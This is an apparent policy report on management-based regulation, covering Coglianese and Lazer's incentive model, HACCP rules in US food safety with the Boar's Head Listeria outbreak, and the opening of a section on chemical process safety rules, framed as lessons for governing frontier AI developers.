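# Management-based regulation in food safety, chemical accidents, financial fraud and offshore energy: what transfers to AI governance

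## What management-based regulation is and when it should work

Under management-based regulation, the government requires a firm to study the hazards of its own operations, write a plan for controlling them and, in most versions, carry out the plan. The government sets general criteria for the plan, and the firm chooses the equipment, the procedures and often the numerical limits. US regulators have applied such rules to chemical plants since 1992 and to meat plants since the late 1990s, and regulators in several countries use them for mines, railways, pipelines and offshore oil platforms.

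More recently, California, New York and Illinois have extended the approach to artificial intelligence by enacting laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the three laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a developer's written plan for identifying and controlling severe risks from its models. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* requires a large frontier developer to write one, implement it and publish it on its website.

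Lawmakers need to know whether requiring firms to write and follow their own safety plans makes those firms safer. Some firms may respond with paper compliance, producing the required plans and records without changing how they control risk. The best available evidence comes from other industries, which have had such rules for decades. Their results are mixed, and some theory helps explain why the same kind of rule might work in one industry and fail in another.

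### Planning, acting and output

Most of that theory goes back to *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003). Scholars had usually treated regulation as a choice between mandating a technology and mandating a result, and Coglianese and Lazer set out management-based regulation as a third option. They divide any organisation's work into three stages, which are planning, acting and outputs. The outputs include the goods a firm sells and side effects on other people, such as pollution, injuries or contaminated food. All regulation ultimately aims to change those side effects, but a rule can apply to any of the three stages.

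Prescriptive regulation, which Coglianese and Lazer call technology-based, applies at the acting stage and specifies the equipment or steps that a firm must use. Performance-based regulation applies at the output stage and sets a measurable result, such as a limit on emissions, but lets the firm choose the method. Management-based regulation applies at the planning stage and requires the firm itself to plan for and manage the risk. The criteria for the plan typically cover identifying hazards, reducing them, monitoring and correcting problems, training staff, and evaluating and revising the plan.

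One industry can be subject to all three. The National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design*, part of a 2018 study of high-hazard industries, gives the example of US pipelines. Engineers understand well how steel pipe corrodes from the outside, and a low-voltage current prevents it almost anywhere, so the federal pipeline regulator requires every operator to install that protection. Pipes can also split under too much pressure, so the regulator supplies a formula for the maximum safe operating pressure, and designers can stay within it by varying the steel, the wall thickness or the fabrication method. Damage from excavators and ploughs is harder to regulate in either of these ways, because the danger depends on who lives, digs or farms near each stretch of pipe. The regulator therefore requires each operator to write its own damage-prevention programme and decide where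 protective casings, patrols or public awareness campaigns are worthwhile. It also imposes one prescriptive rule, a requirement to use "call before you dig" notification systems.

The vocabulary is not fully settled. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, from the same study, sorts rules by whether they require an action or a result, and by whether they target a single contributor to a problem or the whole problem. Management-based rules require actions aimed at the whole problem. The scheme also includes a fourth type, which requires a result for the whole problem through general duties to keep a workplace safe and liability for harm. Liability applies only after harm occurs, and firms may discount it because they expect no accident or because insurance and bankruptcy limit what they would pay.

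Some professionals call management-based rules "performance-based", which can wrongly suggest that the rules guarantee a result. A management-based rule is also prescriptive in the ordinary sense, since it dictates how a firm must manage itself and allows no substitute. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, reserve the term "management-based regulation" for requirements that government imposes. The term therefore excludes similar requirements that trade associations impose on their members, as well as voluntary government programmes that reward firms for good management.

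### Two conditions that favour the approach

Coglianese and Lazer argue that the right instrument for a problem depends on what the agency can find out cheaply, because agencies have limited budgets and know less than the firms they regulate. If an agency could research, write, monitor and enforce rules for nothing, any of the three instruments would work. It could write an infinitely detailed list of required technologies and update it with every invention, or it could measure every side effect and tax it at exactly the right rate. In practice, the choice depends mostly on how much it costs to measure results and how much firms differ.

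Performance-based regulation cannot be used when performance is too expensive to measure. An agency can enforce an emissions limit only if it can tell whether a plant has exceeded it. A good proxy can replace direct measurement. For example, an agency can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from its inputs. But many hazards have no such proxy. Laboratory tests for bacteria in meat may come back after the meat has shipped. Chemical explosions are so rare that a plant that has gone ten years without one may be well run or just lucky, and a rule that applies only after an explosion comes too late to prevent it. An agency that insists on measuring something anyway runs into what the National Academies call the streetlight effect, after the drunk who looks for lost keys under the lamppost because the light is better there. It may hold firms to a number that is easy to collect but has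 little to do with the disaster it wants to prevent.

Prescriptive regulation doesn't suit an industry whose firms vary. Coglianese and Lazer count an industry as homogeneous only if most firms have similar operations and the technology stays fairly stable over time. If firms differ, a single required method will demand too much of some and too little of others. The method also goes out of date when technology changes quickly, and it may keep firms from adopting a better one until the agency finishes amending its rules.

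The two conditions give four combinations:

| | Firms alike, technology stable | Firms differ, or technology changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Results cheap to measure** | Prescriptive or performance-based | Performance-based |
| **Results costly to measure** | Prescriptive | Management-based |

Management-based regulation thus has its strongest case in the bottom right-hand corner, where both alternatives fail. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Starobin, 2020) describes it as a way for firms to use what they already know about their own operations to look for cheaper or better measures than a regulator would have thought of. Managers may also comply more readily with rules they wrote themselves. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that its uses are too varied and change too fast for fixed rules.

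Coglianese and Lazer make only a modest claim for management-based regulation. They recommend it, "if nowhere else", where the other two instruments are not feasible, but do not argue that it will work well there. They also judge success by whether a rule advances its goal, setting aside whether the benefits exceed the costs. Coglianese and Nash reviewed environmental programmes of this type and found that management-based strategies can improve performance, but doubted that the gains would be large or reliable enough to make them the mainstay of environmental protection.

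Coglianese and Lazer concede at the end of their article that the conditions in which the rival instruments fail, and management-based regulation looks most attractive, also make it hard for government to recognise good management. An agency that cannot measure results has no easy way to check that a plan has worked. If every firm is different, the agency also has no standard plan to compare each firm's plan against, so it will have trouble telling a serious plan from an empty one.

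Management-based regulation also depends on firms' own abilities. When the US pipeline regulator extended its planning requirements from large transmission pipelines to local gas distribution, the rule covered hundreds of small utilities. Many complained that they lacked the engineers to carry out a risk analysis, and preferred to be told what to do. The agency eventually worked with small operators to develop software, called SHRIMP, that helps them produce a plan. According to the National Academies, larger operators tended to favour planning rules for the flexibility that small ones found burdensome.

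### The firm's decision in two stages

Knowing more about a hazard does not give a firm a reason to act on it. Firms do have some private reasons to manage risk, since a food company that poisons its customers will not last long, but those reasons cover only part of what the public would want. To work out when a planning rule can close the gap, Coglianese and Lazer model the choice as a firm would see it, using five quantities:

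- **Cp** is the cost of planning. The firm knows it from the start.
- **P1** is the expected penalty for having no plan.
- **P2** is the expected penalty for having a plan and not carrying it out.
- **M** is the firm's net payoff from carrying out the plan, leaving penalties aside. It can be positive or negative, and the firm learns it only by planning.
- **E(M)** is the payoff that the firm expects before it has planned.

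P1 and P2 are expected penalties, meaning the size of the sanction multiplied by the chance of incurring it. If a regulator catches one offender in twenty and fines each one it catches $1 million, the expected penalty is $50,000. A regulator can therefore raise P1 or P2 by finding more violations or by punishing each one more heavily.

At Stage I the firm decides whether to plan. If it does not, it pays P1 and the matter ends. If it does, it spends Cp, learns M and moves to Stage II, where it either carries out the plan and receives M or shelves it and pays P2. The firm carries out the plan when M is greater than −P2, so it accepts a loss only if the loss is smaller than the penalty for shelving the plan. Anticipating this, the firm plans at Stage I when E(M) − Cp is greater than −P1.

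A firm that is free to shelve bad plans will carry out only the profitable ones. Without government intervention, E(M) is therefore the chance of finding a profitable plan multiplied by what that plan would earn. If government can force the firm to carry out unprofitable plans, E(M) also includes their losses.

Which mandate a problem needs depends on what the firm would do if both penalties were zero. That depends on whether the firm expects planning to be worth its cost and whether the resulting plan turns out to be profitable, which gives four scenarios.

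| Scenario | Before planning | After planning | Mandate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | E(M) − Cp > 0 | M > 0 | None |
| B | E(M) − Cp < 0 | M > 0 | Planning only |
| C | E(M) − Cp > 0 | M < 0 | Carrying out the plan |
| D | E(M) − Cp < 0 | M < 0 | Both |

In Scenario A, the firm's interests already lead it to plan and to act. The European Commission's voluntary environmental management scheme is based on the theory that pollution is often a sign of wasted material, so a firm that looks for waste may save money. Many firms have joined, although Coglianese and Lazer say some may have done so for the publicity.

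In Scenario B, a firm would profit from carrying out a plan but does not expect enough profit to justify looking for one. The regulator only needs to get the firm to plan. Once the firm has paid for the search, it will act on what it finds because doing so is profitable. Massachusetts based its toxic chemicals law on this idea, and requires firms to make a plan but not to carry it out. The regulator's task is comparatively light, and may only involve checking that the firm put real effort into the study, for instance by hiring people with the right training. Subsidies for planning, such as free expert advice, can have the same effect as a penalty.

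In Scenario C, the firm plans willingly but finds a measure whose benefits exceed its cost only when the public's benefits are counted along with the firm's. The firm will not adopt the measure on its own, so the government has to enforce the second stage.

Scenario D combines both problems, and Coglianese and Lazer think it is probably the most common. Their example is food safety. Investigators can rarely trace an illness back to a particular processing plant, so plants have too little reason to look for contamination or pay to prevent it. The regulator then has to judge the quality of the plants' plans and also check that the plants carry them out. Firms will not carry out costly plans if the regulator can judge only the plans themselves, and they will write plans that are cheap to follow if it can check only compliance.

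### How enforcement can discourage honest planning

The two mandates interfere with each other. Coglianese and Lazer show this with a small numerical example. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 10% chance that planning will uncover a change worth $1 million to it, and a 90% chance that planning will uncover nothing useful or something that would lose money. With no regulator involved, it can ignore the losing ideas:

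E(M) = 0.10 × $1,000,000 = $100,000

The firm will plan as long as planning costs less than $100,000. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator would force the firm to spend $2 million on it:

E(M) = (0.10 × $1,000,000) − (0.10 × $2,000,000) = −$100,000

The firm now expects to lose money by looking, even if planning were free, so it will not look if it has a choice. The public loses because nobody discovers the $2 million safety measure or the profitable change, which the firm might have made voluntarily and which would also have benefited the public.

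A lower penalty does not solve the problem. If P2 were $500,000, a firm that found the costly hazard would pay the penalty rather than spend $2 million to fix it. Its expected loss from bad news would fall to $50,000 and E(M) would rise to $50,000, so it would be willing to plan again if planning cost little, but the hazard would remain. To get the hazard fixed, P2 has to exceed $2 million, and at that level the firm would rather not find out whether it has the hazard.

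P1, the penalty for having no plan, can restore the incentive to plan. If planning costs $50,000, it leaves the firm $150,000 worse off in expectation, so P1 must be larger than that. If inspectors catch only one missing plan in ten, the fine itself would have to exceed $1.5 million.

Even this analysis treats planning as a yes-or-no choice, when in practice a firm chooses how hard to look for hazards and how much of what it finds to write down. A large P1 ensures that the firm produces a document, but not that the document mentions the $2 million hazard. A firm that leaves the hazard out escapes both penalties unless someone else finds it. Coglianese and Lazer see the same danger in the food rules, because a plant's expertise is most valuable for finding hazards that an outsider would miss, and those are the hazards it can most safely keep to itself.

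Paper compliance is therefore a predictable response to the incentives, and it need not involve outright lying. A firm can commission a quick study, copy a template, list the familiar hazards and file the result. The National Academies report that offshore workers call this "pencil-whipping", meaning extensive documentation with little relation to practice. They also cite research suggesting that planning rules can become less effective after the first few years, once managers have dealt with the easier problems and the annual plan has become paperwork for at least some firms.

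Coglianese and Lazer propose making planning transparent enough for the regulator to evaluate the underlying data independently. They suggest punishing data falsification, protecting whistleblowers, and independently measuring at least some of what firms report. The regulator also needs staff who can tell whether a firm's proposed plan follows from its data, which is hard if the firm knows much more than the regulator does.

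The model also simplifies by treating the firm as a single calculating actor that knows the odds of unwelcome news. Coglianese and Lazer mention a different view, in which managers have limited attention and settle for whatever works well enough. On that view, a planning rule could help just by drawing managers' attention to a neglected risk, and firms would have less incentive to avoid looking than the model implies. The two views lead to different predictions about industries where firms must plan but need not act, and choosing between them requires evidence.

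### Choices in designing the rules

A legislature that chooses management-based regulation leaves four further choices open. They come up in every industry that uses it, and they largely determine how easily a firm can get away with an empty plan.

The criteria for a plan can be loose or tight. Massachusetts requires firms to make a "comprehensive economic and technical evaluation" of ways to use fewer toxic chemicals and adds little beyond that. The federal rule on chemical accidents lists eight matters that operating procedures must cover, from initial startup to equipment inspections. Loose criteria leave inspectors without a firm basis for rejecting a bad plan and let a sympathetic inspector read every ambiguity in the company's favour. Tight criteria are easier to enforce but take away the flexibility that was the reason for choosing management-based regulation.

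Agencies have tried several ways around the dilemma. Some keep the binding rule general and publish detailed guidance that is formally optional, though firms may come to treat it as binding. Others combine the planning rule with prescriptive or performance-based rules for the hazards they understand best, which is the usual pattern in the industries the National Academies studied. The US pipeline regulator began with broad requirements and has made them more specific over the years because of concerns about ambiguity and some operators' safety.

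Criteria can also specify in detail what a plan must contain without specifying how safe the firm must be. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, argues that AI laws have this gap because none yet requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately.

A second choice is whether the regulator must approve plans. It can require approval before the firm begins work, collect plans without approving them, or leave them in the firm's files and read them during an inspection or after an accident. The case for early approval is strongest where the criteria are vague, since the firm learns what the regulator will accept, and where firms have reason to obscure what they know. Early approval is also expensive. Britain and Norway require offshore operators to satisfy the regulator before they start, and both keep a large expert staff for fewer than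 500 installations between them. The regulator still has to inspect later, and an agency with thousands of sites and few experts may not realistically be able to approve plans in advance.

Regulators also have to decide who inspects, how often, and with what skills. Coglianese and Lazer argue that how often inspectors should visit depends on what they need to see. An occasional visit will establish whether a firm has installed refrigeration equipment, but not whether workers keep surfaces clean every day, because they may clean only when the inspector is there. Inspectors' skills often limit oversight more than the frequency of visits does. Inspectors who have spent their careers confirming from a checklist that a valve is present and working cannot readily judge whether a risk analysis is sound. Audits of management systems are also slow. Canada's energy regulator told the National Academies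 that a single audit could take it nearly a year with the staff it had.

Governments short of inspectors can use third-party audits, in which a body outside both the firm and the regulator checks the firm's plan or conduct. Specialist auditors may know an industry better than civil servants do, and using them saves public money. But in many schemes the firm chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The regulator then has to monitor the auditor as well as the firm.

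Lastly, the rules must specify what outsiders can see. Massachusetts treats toxic chemical plans as proprietary and keeps them from the public, so neighbours and campaigners cannot use them to put pressure on a plant. California requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. Coglianese and Crum leave open whether AI developers should give their test results only to regulators or to everyone. Publication lets outsiders compare a firm's conduct with its promises, which partly makes up for a regulator's shortage of staff. But it also gives the firm's lawyers a reason to remove anything specific enough to be used against the firm. Environmental regulators in the United States faced a similar problem when companies worried that their internal audits would become evidence in enforcement cases. The government assured them that it would generally not use the audits that way.

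## Food safety: hazard plans in meat, seafood and juice plants

For most of the twentieth century, US meat inspectors relied on sight and smell. Federal law requires the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) to keep inspectors in meat plants, where they examine carcasses and check that the premises are clean. This "poke and sniff" method can detect diseased animals and spoiled meat but not bacteria, because contaminated meat often looks and smells fresh. Processing lines also became faster, which put more pressure on inspectors' time.

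The problem became public in early 1993, when undercooked hamburgers from the Jack in the Box restaurant chain, contaminated with the bacterium *E. coli* O157:H7, made about 700 people ill and killed four children. The beef had passed federal inspection. In 1994 USDA declared this strain an adulterant in ground beef, so companies may not sell raw ground beef containing it. In 1996 the department issued a broader rule requiring meat and poultry plants to adopt Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), a planning method that, according to Food Safety Magazine, dates from the early US space programme. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees most other foods, issued HACCP rules for seafood in 1995 and juice in 2001.

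Food processing met both conditions that favour a planning rule. Contamination varies even within a single lot, as Coglianese and Lazer point out, so a reliable test of finished food would take many samples. Plants also differ widely. FDA found that even among fruit juice processors, no two used the same raw materials, techniques or buildings.

### A HACCP plan for liverwurst

Liverwurst production illustrates how the method works. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), USDA's inspection arm, described the process at one Virginia plant (FSIS 2024). Workers cooked the sausages in tanks of hot water, began cooling them by running cool water into the tanks, moved them on racks to blast coolers, and finally packaged them.

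A plant writing a HACCP plan for this line would start with a flow chart and ask what could go wrong at each stage. Raw pork may carry *Salmonella*. Some other bacteria form spores that survive cooking, and the bacteria multiply if the sausage cools too slowly. *Listeria*, which lives in damp corners of food plants and grows even in a refrigerator, can get onto the sausage after cooking. The plant then judges whether each hazard is reasonably likely to occur. For each hazard that is, the plan must include a critical control point, a stage where the plant can eliminate the hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level.

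For the first two hazards, the plan might look like this. The temperatures and times are illustrative.

| | Cooking | Cooling |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazard** | *Salmonella* survives in the meat | Spores grow into bacteria |
| **Critical control point** | Hot-water tank | Cool water and blast cooler |
| **Critical limit** | Centre of the sausage reaches 71°C | Centre falls from 54°C to 27°C within 90 minutes |
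| **Monitoring** | Worker checks the thickest sausage in each batch with a probe | Probe logs the temperature throughout |
| **Corrective action** | Hold the batch, then recook or destroy it | Hold the batch, then test or destroy it |
| **Records** | Time, temperature, worker's initials, any failure | Temperature log, any failure |

If the probe reads 66°C at the end of cooking, the plant must do more than recook the batch. It must find and fix the cause, such as a failing heater or an overloaded tank, confirm that the tank is back under control and take steps to prevent a repeat. It must also test its thermometers and review its logs. The HACCP rule lets the plant choose its own limits and procedures. FSIS does not approve the plan in advance, but its inspectors may read the plan and the records, take their own samples and later find the plan inadequate.

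*Listeria* is harder to fit into the table because it reaches food from a drain, a rack or a worker's glove after the cooking step that would have killed it, and no single temperature reading can show whether it is there. If a plant concludes that its cleaning routine makes contamination unlikely, its HACCP plan needs no critical control point for *Listeria*. Because the rest of the plan depends on the hazard analysis, a plant that leaves out a hazard or wrongly rates it as unlikely can follow every later step and still miss the danger.

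### Early compliance

Many early plans had incomplete hazard analyses. In 2000 and 2001 USDA reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant HACCP violations in 44 of them. In 42 of those 44, the hazard analysis was incomplete. Coglianese and Lazer take these figures from a 2002 report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The 47 plants were slightly under 1% of those USDA inspected, so the failure rate may not hold for the whole industry.

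The figures also do not show whether firms avoided looking for hazards that would be expensive to control or lacked the skill to find them. A small plant with no microbiologist might write an incomplete hazard analysis in good faith.

USDA had inspectors in every plant who could check whether workers were following the plan, but most of them lacked the expertise to judge whether the plan itself was sound. Officials in the department's two largest inspection offices told GAO that, with their current staff, they might need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. Meanwhile, a plant could run for years on a plan that no expert had read, and the wait would start again each time the plant changed its process. GAO also found that inspectors did not consistently identify repeat violations, partly because USDA had no uniform criteria for what counted as a repeat.

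FDA had far fewer inspectors for seafood. They visited each fish processor about once a year and examined one product line, usually a high-risk one. In about half of the visits that line was not running, so the inspectors could only read the paperwork. Even when it was running, they were unlikely to see how workers responded to an unusual failure. Three years after the seafood rule took effect, most fish processors' plans still did not comply with it. Canada had enough staff to require approval of fish processors' plans in advance.

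A critic cited by Coglianese and Lazer warned that companies had little reason not to falsify their HACCP records, since the rules gave no special protection to employees who reported it. The compliance figures show that thousands of plants had adopted HACCP before regulators could evaluate their plans, but not whether falsification was common.

### Contamination and illness after the rules

Contamination nevertheless fell. USDA tested meat and poultry for *Salmonella* before and after plants adopted HACCP, and found it 10 to 60% less often afterwards, depending on the product. The combined incidence of illness from the seven kinds of foodborne bacteria that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. For seafood, FDA had no comparable data on bacteria but found better sanitary practices.

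These are before-and-after comparisons with no control group, and Coglianese and Lazer caution that other factors may have contributed. For example, restaurants had reason to cook hamburgers more thoroughly after 1993, and the CDC figures include infections from foods that no HACCP rule covered. USDA also introduced limits on *Salmonella* in the same 1996 rule, so even in a well-controlled comparison it would be hard to separate the effect of the plans from that of the limits. According to the Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, USDA had estimated beforehand that the rule would cost industry $2.2 billion over 20 years, while admitting that it was "without the knowledge to predict the effectiveness of the requirements".

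The evidence on juice comes from a stronger design. Buzby and Crutchfield, two USDA economists, trace the juice rule to a 1996 *E. coli* outbreak that investigators attributed to apple juice. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, estimate from CDC data on illnesses and outbreaks from 1998 to 2008 that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a group that a rule covers with the change over the same period in a group that it does not cover, which subtracts any decline in food poisoning common to both groups.

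Minor and Parrett's estimate is good evidence that the juice rule worked, but less clear evidence that planning worked, because the rule also sets a result that processors must achieve. Food Safety Magazine reports that after the 1996 outbreak, a federal advisory committee recommended combining HACCP with a "5-log reduction", and that FDA adopted this standard. It requires treatment that kills at least 99,999 of every 100,000 of the relevant bacteria, which pasteurisation does easily. A critic in the Mercatus Center's account argues that pasteurisation, not HACCP, solved the juice problem. The estimate cannot rule that out, because processors had to meet both requirements. FDA also finalised a rule in July 1998 requiring warning labels on untreated juice, and comparing juice with other foods would not separate the labels' effect from that of the juice rule.

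FDA estimated the recurring cost of the juice rule at $23 million a year. At that rate, each illness prevented cost roughly $45,000 to $50,000. The true figure may be lower because official counts miss many cases of food poisoning.

More recent federal figures show that the problem is still large, especially for *Salmonella*. CDC attributes about 1.35 million illnesses and 420 deaths a year in the United States to *Salmonella*, most of them from food. USDA estimates that chicken causes 125,000 of the infections and turkey 43,000, according to NTD's *USDA Withdraws Proposed Rule to Limit Salmonella in Raw Poultry*. *Listeria* infects far fewer people, about 1,600 a year, but kills about 260 of them.

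Contamination of ready-to-eat meat is rare by comparison. FSIS's *Review of the Boar's Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025) reports that 0.187% of about 15,000 routine samples from fiscal year 2023, or about 28, contained *Listeria monocytogenes*, the dangerous species. The agency credits its *Listeria* controls with a significant decline in such findings over two decades, but this too is a comparison over time without a control group.

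The picture for raw poultry is less encouraging. SEJ's *More Dangerous, Drug-Resistant Salmonella Rising In US Poultry* (2026) reports warnings from farming advocates that the *Salmonella* in raw poultry increasingly belongs to the strains most likely to cause severe illness and is becoming more resistant to antibiotics. If they are right, the number of contaminated samples could fall without consumers being any safer.

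### Salmonella limits and the Supreme Beef ruling

USDA's *Salmonella* limits were meant to make up for the difficulty of judging hazard plans. The 1996 rule set a maximum share of samples that could test positive for each type of raw product, such as 7.5% for ground beef. Plants still decided how to control contamination, but USDA could now check their results against a limit. If a plant failed three rounds of testing, the department could suspend inspection. That closes a plant in practice, because a company cannot legally sell meat without the federal mark of inspection.

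Supreme Beef, a Texas company that ground beef bought from slaughterhouses, failed three rounds of *Salmonella* testing. When USDA moved to suspend inspection, the company sued. In *Supreme Beef Processors v. USDA* (2001), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled that the department had exceeded its authority. The law allowed USDA to act against meat prepared in insanitary conditions. But *Salmonella* could already have been in the beef when it reached Supreme Beef, so a failed test did not prove that anything was wrong in the company's plant. USDA also did not treat *Salmonella* as an adulterant in raw meat, since ordinary cooking kills it.

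USDA kept testing after the ruling, but it could no longer close a plant solely for failing the *Salmonella* standard. A failure became a reason to look more closely at the plant's plan and sanitation. Enforcement therefore depended again on inspectors' ability to judge a plan, and GAO reported the following year that most could not.

The juice limit avoids the difficulty in *Supreme Beef* because it applies to the treatment, which the processor controls. Plants that sell raw meat and poultry have no equivalent step, because the customer does the cooking. A limit on raw poultry has to apply either to the plant's methods or to the contamination in its product, and some of that contamination arrives with the birds.

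In August 2024 USDA tried again with a proposal for raw poultry. The department argued that its existing standards had made chicken less likely to test positive for *Salmonella* but had not visibly reduced human illness. It therefore proposed to treat chicken and turkey products as adulterated, and keep them off the market, if they contained a high level of *Salmonella* or any detectable amount of the most virulent types. CIDRAP's *USDA withdraws proposal to reduce Salmonella in poultry* gives the threshold as more than 10 colony-forming units per gram, a measure of living bacteria. Every poultry slaughterhouse would also have needed written procedures for preventing contamination and a microbial monitoring programme, according to the food law blog Daily Intake (2025).

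FSIS withdrew the whole proposal on 25 April 2025. FSIS (2025) cited the public comments and said it would consider whether to update the existing *Salmonella* standards. Super (2025), writing for the chicken industry in *FSIS withdraws proposed Salmonella Framework*, reported that the agency's authority to set limits for finished products was among the most disputed issues in those comments. USDA's power to enforce a measured limit on raw meat or poultry was still disputed nearly 25 years after *Supreme Beef*.

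The department has since turned to a voluntary pilot, announced on 26 June 2026. Participating plants may add one or more validated critical control points for *Salmonella* to their HACCP plans, or they may carry out biomapping, which means measuring *Salmonella* at successive points along the line to see where contamination rises and falls. The Poultry Site's *USDA launches Salmonella pilot project for raw poultry plants* (2026) reports that plants may also ask to sample carcasses less often than the rules require, and may support the request with their biomapping results. The pilot could give plants much better information about their processes, but unlike the withdrawn proposal, it would not keep heavily contaminated chicken off the market.

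Measurement has also become a point of dispute. In June 2026 the advocacy group Consumer Reports asked USDA for information about *Salmonella* tests that the department had once approved but now considered unsatisfactory because of false positives (Beach, 2026, *Consumer Reports wants USDA to release information about Salmonella testing*).

### Listeria at Boar's Head

The liverwurst process described above comes from a plant in Jarratt, Virginia, that belonged to Boar's Head, a large maker of deli meats. In 2024 liverwurst from the plant caused a *Listeria* outbreak that made 61 people ill in 19 states. Sixty went to hospital and ten died. It was the deadliest US *Listeria* outbreak since the one in 2011 caused by contaminated melons from Jensen Farms, which a private auditor had just rated highly.

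Boar's Head had a HACCP plan and a separate *Listeria* programme. Federal rules give makers of ready-to-eat meat three ways to control *Listeria* after cooking. Under Alternative 1, a plant uses both a treatment that kills the bacteria on the finished product and an ingredient or process that limits their growth. Alternative 2 requires only one of those. Alternative 3, which the company's Jarratt plant used, allows a plant to rely on sanitation alone. In its hazard analysis, the company rated *Listeria* as "not reasonably likely to occur", reasoning that cleaning and good employee practices would prevent it.

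Its written procedures did not support that confidence. FSIS's *Revision of the NOTICE of SUSPENSION* (2024) describes a single large processing room with no walls between the lines. Workers moved pallet jacks, trolleys for lifting and moving racks of meat, among all the lines and coolers. The quality manager told investigators that employees had to change aprons, gloves and arm covers before moving to a line with a different product, but the company had not written this rule down. The investigators saw employees move between lines without changing.

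Virginia state inspectors, working to federal rules under an agreement with FSIS, had recorded poor sanitation at Jarratt for years. Between 19 January and 18 July 2024 they carried out 1,048 inspection tasks and wrote 35 noncompliance records. They found meat residue from earlier shifts on equipment, black mould, insects, leaking pipes and a cooler with blood on the floor. *Boar's Head inspection documents show years of safety problems preceded outbreak* (Beach, 2026) describes similar findings going back to at least 2019. An in-depth federal assessment in September 2022 also found that the company's *Listeria* monitoring plan omitted some surfaces that touched food.

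FSIS took no enforcement action over any of this in the six months before the investigation. The plant had to clean up after each record, and then production continued. In terms of Coglianese and Lazer's model, the expected penalty for neglecting the plan was low, at least until people fell ill.

The algorithm FSIS uses to find plants with high rates of violations related to public health did not flag Jarratt either. The plant's rate for April to June 2024 was 1.47%, below the early-warning threshold of 2.49%. Because the rate is a percentage of inspection tasks, a large plant with many tasks can accumulate many violations and stay below the threshold. The formula also gave no extra weight to multiple violations that pointed to the same hazard, such as standing water, condensation and residue in a plant that relied entirely on sanitation. FSIS later concluded that inspectors needed better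 training and tools to recognise when repeated violations indicated a systemic failure.

Product testing did not catch the problem. FSIS sampled Jarratt's products once a month, its highest routine frequency, and every result in the six months before the investigation was acceptable. If one package in every hundred contained *Listeria*, a year's twelve random samples would still have about an 89% chance of all coming back clean (0.99^12). The company also tested surfaces for *Listeria* species in general. When it got a presumptive positive, it cleaned and retested the spot but did not test whether the species was the dangerous one.

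Illnesses led FSIS to open an investigation on 12 July 2024. On 25 July, Maryland's health department confirmed *Listeria* in an unopened package of liverwurst from a shop, and FSIS suspended the plant's liverwurst line the same day. FSIS investigators had just taken 81 samples at the plant, and only one, from a pallet jack, tested positive. Genetic sequencing then matched the Maryland sample to the outbreak, and on 29 July FSIS suspended all production. The company eventually recalled more than 7 million pounds of meat. FSIS judged the HACCP plan inadequate only after the liverwurst had killed people, when it told the company in the suspension notice that the plan was inadequate because the test results contradicted the hazard analysis.

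How much each failure contributed to the outbreak is still uncertain. FSIS says inadequate sanitation "may have contributed." Natalie Dyenson, the company's chief food safety officer, blames specific problems with liverwurst equipment and production. She argues that the dried residue was less dangerous than it sounds because cooking had already killed the germs in it. But *Listeria* can also arrive after cooking, and FSIS warns that residue gives the bacteria a place to survive and grow. In either case, the hazard the company had rated as unlikely occurred, and neither its own checks nor the government's caught it in time.

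FSIS inspectors now check every ready-to-eat plant weekly for specific *Listeria* risks, including condensation, leaking roofs, cracked floors, construction work and positive results from the company's own tests. The agency's laboratories test for all *Listeria* species, because finding harmless species suggests that conditions would also suit the dangerous one. In 2025, FSIS also prioritized in-depth assessments of plants that rely on sanitation alone. In October 2026, it was preparing to test more at the shops where staff slice the meat, according to *USDA to expand testing at deli counters* (Beach, 2026). Most of these measures give the regulator its own information, so it depends less on the company's rating of the hazard.

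The Jarratt plant reopened in February 2026 with new floors, drains and air filtration. Quality Assurance Magazine reports that it now operates under the stricter Alternative 2, and Food Safety Magazine reports that federal inspectors have taken over from the state. It is unclear whether anyone will face criminal charges. In *I asked USDA where the Boar's Head criminal investigation stands*, Marler (2026) describes asking for the status of any referral to prosecutors and receiving 78 pages of records that did not answer the question.

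Problems have continued at another Boar's Head plant, in Petersburg, Virginia. WUSF's *Boar's Head reopens Virginia deli meat plant tied to deadly listeria outbreak* (2026) describes dozens of noncompliance records from the second half of 2025. Some were for residue and dripping condensation, and others were for employees not following the company's own written procedures for *Listeria* testing. In October an inspector who found dirty ham moulds noted that it was the fifth such violation in a month.

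FSIS can impose much heavier consequences than another written record. On 3 April 2026 it suspended inspection of fully cooked products at the meat company JBS's plant in Moberly, Missouri. The line was still closed in late July (Parker, 2026, *Long-closed JBS production line expected to reopen after listeria found in April*). JBS took about four and a half months to get every line running again (Patton, 2026, *JBS Moberly plant back open, documents detail sanitation concerns*).

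## Chemical accidents: process safety rules and the Texas City explosion

Regulators can test meat for bacteria, but, as Coglianese and Lazer point out, no laboratory test can show whether a plant handles dangerous chemicals safely. US rules on process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases, therefore depend heavily on firms' own planning.

The rules were a response to a toxic gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed more than 2,000 people in 1984. In 1990 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for worker safety, proposed a standard for managing hazardous chemical processes. Congress amended the Clean Air Act that year to require one, and OSHA issued its Process Safety Management (PSM) standard in 1992. The same amendments required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to protect people outside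 the plant, and EPA issued its Risk Management Program (RMP) rule in 1996.

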